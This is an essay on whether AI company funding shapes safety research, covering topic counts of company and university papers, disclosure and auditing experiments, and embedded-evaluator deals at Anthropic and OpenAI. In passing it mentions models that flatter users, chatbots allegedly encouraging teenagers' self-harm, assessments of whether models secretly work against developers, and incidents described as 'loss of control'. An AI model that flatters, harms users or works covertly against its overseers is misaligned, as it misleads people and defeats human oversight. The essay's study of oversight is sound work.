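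But AI companies can be frank about one harm and quiet about another. Amodei's essays on losing control of AI are little evidence that Anthropic would publish a study showing that its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. For harms like that, soft drinks may be a better comparison than tobacco. Soft drink makers don't deny that obesity is dangerous, but they pay for research on exercise, and lack of exercise is also a real part of the problem. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% looked at physical inactivity as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. An AI company that studied future catastrophe and neglected present harm would be making a similar choice, whether or not it meant to distract anyone.

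Outsiders have less access to evidence about AI than they had about smoking. Doctors could count cancers among smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can read its logs without its help. Historians of tobacco also have millions of pages of internal company documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* says that researchers could examine the industry's influence on science only because these documents were released. Researchers who study AI companies have a few leaks and lawsuits, so the lack of proof that these companies deliberately steer research is weak evidence that they don't.

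### What company and university papers cover

Strauss and colleagues provide the most direct measurement in AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 795 from six American universities. An OpenAI model sorted each paper into one of eight categories:

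- testing and evaluation
- alignment, or making systems act as people intend
- risks after release, including persuasion and addictiveness
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing, while only universities paid attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues do not provide a table of the number of papers in each category, and the categories slightly exaggerate the contrast. Each paper could have only one label, and several papers on chatbots that flatter their users were counted as alignment, although flattery is a problem people encounter in everyday use.

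The best-known result from Strauss and colleagues is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms, compared with 6% of university papers. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasive". To avoid counting joint papers twice, they gave each institution credit in proportion to its number of authors, which left 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Their counts for each area, converted here to rates per 1,000 papers, show where the gap comes from.

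| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
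| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all the gap is in medicine, misinformation and finance. On persuasion and other effects on behaviour, companies and universities published at almost the same low rate, and none of those papers covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did. This fits the pattern Fabbri and colleagues found in other industries, because customers complain about chatbots that make things up, and a more accurate one is easier to sell. But the numbers are small, and different search terms could change them.

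Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety or reliability than universities did, about one in six compared with one in eight after the adjustment for authorship. Companies evidently don't neglect safety in what they publish, though they may neglect parts of it.

Strauss and colleagues think researchers should use lawsuits to identify which risks need urgent study. They mention the cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. Lawsuits are a reasonable way to find neglected harms that have already happened, but they can't show how much to spend on a future catastrophe, since nobody can sue over it yet.

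The study shows a difference between companies and universities but doesn't establish its cause. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of existential risk, but their counts can't separate the two. Because they looked at papers by company employees, their figures don't show whether a grant changes what a university researcher studies. They also have a stake in the answer, since their project exists to investigate the harms of commercial AI and is funded by foundations.

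### Do any of the other AI studies show a cause?

Gnewuch and Ruas's December 2025 study addresses grants more directly, by examining the funding acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of all papers and companies about a tenth. Although the study's title refers to "Big Tech", it counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry.

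Acknowledgments miss much of the company funding. Researchers sometimes forget to include them, and the salaries of company employees may not appear there. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people named on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships, but only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company. The comparison is rough, since one person may write several papers or none, but it suggests that 10% is too low.

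Gnewuch and Ruas report that papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. The medians are more reliable than these percentages, which were calculated by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers. An h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method inflates the percentage for the smallest group, which was the industry-funded one.

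The study also describes industry-funded research as "insular" because it cites other industry-funded research more than average, but in its results the other two groups favoured their own kind even more. Funding type and citations had only a weak correlation (0.133), which may arise because companies choose good researchers or pay for the computing power that makes a popular paper possible. The study does not separate safety research from the rest of AI, and its data end in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

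Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, mostly from social media, and don't measure AI safety research. In some of the examples, a company's decision changed what researchers could learn. During the 2020 election project, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling readers of its academic partners' research. The measures reduced such content on the platform while the researchers were studying its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone measures the pollution. Meta's decision affected the findings more than the choice of what to study, and nobody has documented anything similar in AI safety.

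Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, suggest a more mundane explanation for the shortage of research on harms that arise in use. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why the field so seldom studies people. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time was the biggest obstacle, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding, at 2.3. Career worries scored 0.93. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

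At those prices, a university group with $10,000 can write ten papers that test models but can't run one such experiment. So universities would lean towards testing even if no company had ever given them money. Some of the pressure comes from inside the university. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser who only wanted to improve scores on standard tests. The student planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate.

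Bo and colleagues discuss company influence only briefly in their results. A policy manager at a nonprofit worried that much of the evidence comes from companies with business reasons to make their models look robust. Others doubted the neutrality of industry research but valued its data and talented staff. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. These are informed opinions, but *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* gives a reason to treat them with care in either direction, because researchers may not know what has influenced them.

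None of this shows that company money has made an AI safety researcher switch topics. A better study would compare what applicants who narrowly won a company grant worked on over the next few years with what those who narrowly missed one did. The two groups would have started with similar interests and abilities, so the money would probably explain any later difference.

### Four replies in the companies' defence

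On most of the measured topics, companies do less research than universities on harms that arise when people use AI, although only the companies have the usage logs. Companies can say that they study what outsiders can't, and this is true of some work, because outsiders lack the access and computing power. But the same argument applies at least as well to harms in use, so if companies divided the work by access, they would study these harms more than universities do. Anthropic's Clio system, which analyses how people use its chatbot while protecting their privacy, shows that such research is possible. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio covered the consumer app but not the traffic from businesses that build Anthropic's models into their own products.

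AI companies can also point out that they publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2023 that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes rate a convincing, flattering answer above a correct one. This is a flaw in a training method behind Anthropic's own products. Google DeepMind's researchers tested their models for dangerous abilities and rated persuasion the highest risk of those they examined. Such papers are good evidence that companies don't bury every unwelcome finding.

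These embarrassing studies are much weaker evidence that companies withhold nothing. Suppose one company publishes five of its six embarrassing studies, and another publishes five of its 50. Outsiders see five from each and can't tell which one withheld more. The published studies are also mostly about flaws that every company's models share. Reporting such a flaw does a company little harm and may even make it look honest, while a study showing that its chatbot harms more teenagers than its rivals' could lose it customers.

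Another reply is that the work might not exist without company money. In the invented example, the public funder would have paid for ten studies of harms in use with or without the company. The company added four, so there are 14 instead of ten, even though such studies fell from 50% to 23% of the total. Anyone who wants to know about a particular harm is better off. On this view, the lower share is no cause for complaint, because the company's research on other topics did not replace these studies.

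The reply works only if the company's studies add to the public ones rather than replace them. If the company hires researchers who would otherwise have written five of the ten public studies of harms, its own four bring the total to nine, which is fewer than if it had paid for no studies at all. In this example, the company does damage once it displaces more than four studies. Companies do hire many academics, but no one has counted the studies those people would have written, so we don't know whether company studies mostly add to public research or replace it.

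The last reply is that the worry about advanced AI predates the companies' money. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, trace it to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2002 and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amodei was discussing it in 2013. If the companies' founders already feared losing control of AI, we would expect them to study that problem, and their research would look much the same whether they sought profit or safety. This is a good reason not to treat every paper on alignment as a product of commercial interest.

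The old worry about powerful AI explains where the safety research agenda came from better than it explains which parts of the agenda grew. Training models on people's ratings of their answers is alignment research, but it also helped OpenAI's and Anthropic's products succeed. A company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to fund research like that, but only the safety reason to fund work that customers will never notice. A researcher who shares the old worry but concludes that nobody should build stronger models will probably have to find another funder.

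## What would make company-funded safety work believable?

Companies will keep funding much AI safety research, and most readers can't check the results. Whether readers should trust those results depends partly on who chose the researchers and who could have blocked publication. Other industries have tried several ways to protect research from its funders' influence, and researchers have tested two of them in experiments.

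### Disclosure

Epoch's main reform after the FrontierMath dispute was to tell contributors who was paying. Such disclosure is easy, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on people who know about it to discount what they hear. Even this step is often missing in technology research, where, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the norms on declaring company money are lenient.

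In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing an adviser's incentive helps the person being advised. Some participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice a little more, but by less than the extra $4, and they earned less than the guessers who did not know.

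Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and because they feel freer to do so after giving fair warning. AI researchers may behave better, since they have reputations to protect and the advisers in the experiment were giving strangers advice about coins. In a later experiment, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict, and more of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose the conflict. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, because it suggests that an evaluator that has to declare its company fees has a reason to refuse them.

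### The right to publish

An evaluator can disclose all its ties to a company and still be unable to publish its findings if the company can block its report. Companies and evaluators argued for much of autumn 2026 about this power over reports from embedded evaluators, the outside testers whom Amodei and Altman had promised to let into their companies.

Outside evaluators typically get a model for a short time before release. METR (2026), for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

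METR took no payment for the Opus 5.5 test, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. Amodei had promised that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

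Anthropic had become more flexible by October 15, when it announced its terms for METR. METR's six researchers at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Newer partners get less access. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, also needs approval to publish.

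METR published two reports under the new terms on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could edit the report might have wanted to remove the second judgment.

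The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still hold back. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it reasonably worried about helping other developers move faster. But the report was about how much AI speeds up AI research, so the evidence and the trade secrets were largely the same, and readers learned that they could not check METR's conclusion.

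*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding about how the company is run, because OpenAI could release a model before the public hears of the problem.

Evaluators may also censor themselves to get invited back. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

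### Pooled money

An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates has another reason to go easy on them. Suppose its only clients are three AI companies that each pay $2 million a year. A report that angers one of them puts a third of its income at risk. If the companies instead pay the $6 million into a common fund, and an independent board decides what to study and whom to hire, the angry company can't punish the evaluator without leaving the fund.

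The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked roughly like this since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers have each provided about half of its core funding for research on air pollution. One scientific committee oversees the choice of studies and another reviews the results, which the institute publishes whether or not they suit the funders.

In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the data. Harvard, which had run one of the studies, asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and in 2000 the new team reported that the original results largely held up. The car makers did not welcome this result, but they could not credibly claim that their opponents had paid for it.

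AI has no close equivalent. The AI Safety Fund pools company money, but the companies' own industry body now runs it. Britain's Alignment Project comes closer, because a government institute sets the priorities, though it pays for research, not inspections of its donors. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for the AI field as one remedy for industry influence. Some evaluators have found their own donors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

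Anthropic chose a more commercial arrangement for its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

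Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it can probably claim not to depend on Anthropic. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

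### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a yearly pollution audit. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, and published the results in 2013. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

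Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

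This is the best evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. But Duflo and her colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed. If an AI company paid into a central pool but no one repeated the auditors' tests, the effect might be smaller.

AI is also much harder to audit than smoke, which has a legal limit and an instrument that measures it. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times that AI has no universal standards for safety and security testing, unlike restaurants, financial services or aviation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to get results that are informative much beyond the test's settings. If two competent teams can test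 the same model and honestly disagree, a second test won't easily expose a dishonest auditor.

Random assignment needs a supply of auditors too. METR is already working inside Anthropic and is also one of the four groups OpenAI has chosen. Drawing lots among so few organisations would often produce the same pairings as now. It could still change their behaviour, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a company to get the next job. It would also meet the objection of Conrad Stosz, the former head of the federal testing agency, that the companies choose who grades them. (His present employer, Transluce, is another of the groups OpenAI chose.)

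### Rights of access

Stosz also told the Associated Press in September that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means". He wanted to know whether they would get enough access to investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. OpenAI answered on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

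| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | One training run in the first phase |
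| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Altman had promised access like an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

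Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored a warning would have good reason to keep quiet.

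Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the four projects are valuable but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

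The Hugging Face investigation shows why access matters. The researchers initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six days over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With a right to the full records from the start, they could have spent more of the six days reading them.

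A legal right of access would let an inspector demand records and interview staff without the company's consent. Bank examiners have similar powers. The law could also protect employees who talk to inspectors. Courts can already force companies to hand over documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

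Legal access also has weaknesses. Inspectors need to understand what they find, and people with that expertise often work for the companies or hope to. A government could use its powers against a company it dislikes, which Anthropic has reason to fear. A report that only officials see would do little to persuade the public.

### What the accord and the state bills would require

The companies that signed the one-page White House accord of September 29 pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but Reuters noted that the accord doesn't set out how the reviews should work. No law requires the reviews, and in practice the companies choose the evaluator, negotiate who pays, and decide with the evaluator what the public will see.

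California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, mainly regulates auditors. As drafted that year, it would require auditors who carry out state-mandated AI audits to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report their misconduct. The bill creates no central pool to pay for audits and no official to assign them, so the company would presumably choose and pay an enrolled auditor. The auditor would have to give its report to the company, but that wouldn't make the report public.

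Illinois' SB 315 appears to go further by requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor and release at least part of the result. If so, it would do more than the accord to ensure that audits happen and that outsiders learn something from them. The company would still choose and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. A register of auditors, like California's, could remove the worst ones, but an auditor in good standing would still depend on its clients for the next contract.

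### Acting before there is a law

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly reply that Congress has passed no law and that somebody has to start. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who sees the confidential material and reports a conclusion is better than no check. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules because it thinks voluntary commitments alone aren't enough.

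The early results give this argument some support. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic within three weeks of the company announcing its new access. Mowshowitz writes that people should be happy the OpenAI assessments are happening at all, since nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

Critics answer that a company can take back what it gives voluntarily. OpenAI promised "employee-like access" and two months later offered short pilots with approved lists of staff, and no evaluator could sue over the change. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

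OpenAI's treatment of its own staff has made the critics more suspicious. That autumn, it fired three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

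A voluntary arrangement can at least make refusals public. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's management, but the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027. By late November, they had not settled its terms, and the first assessment had not begun.
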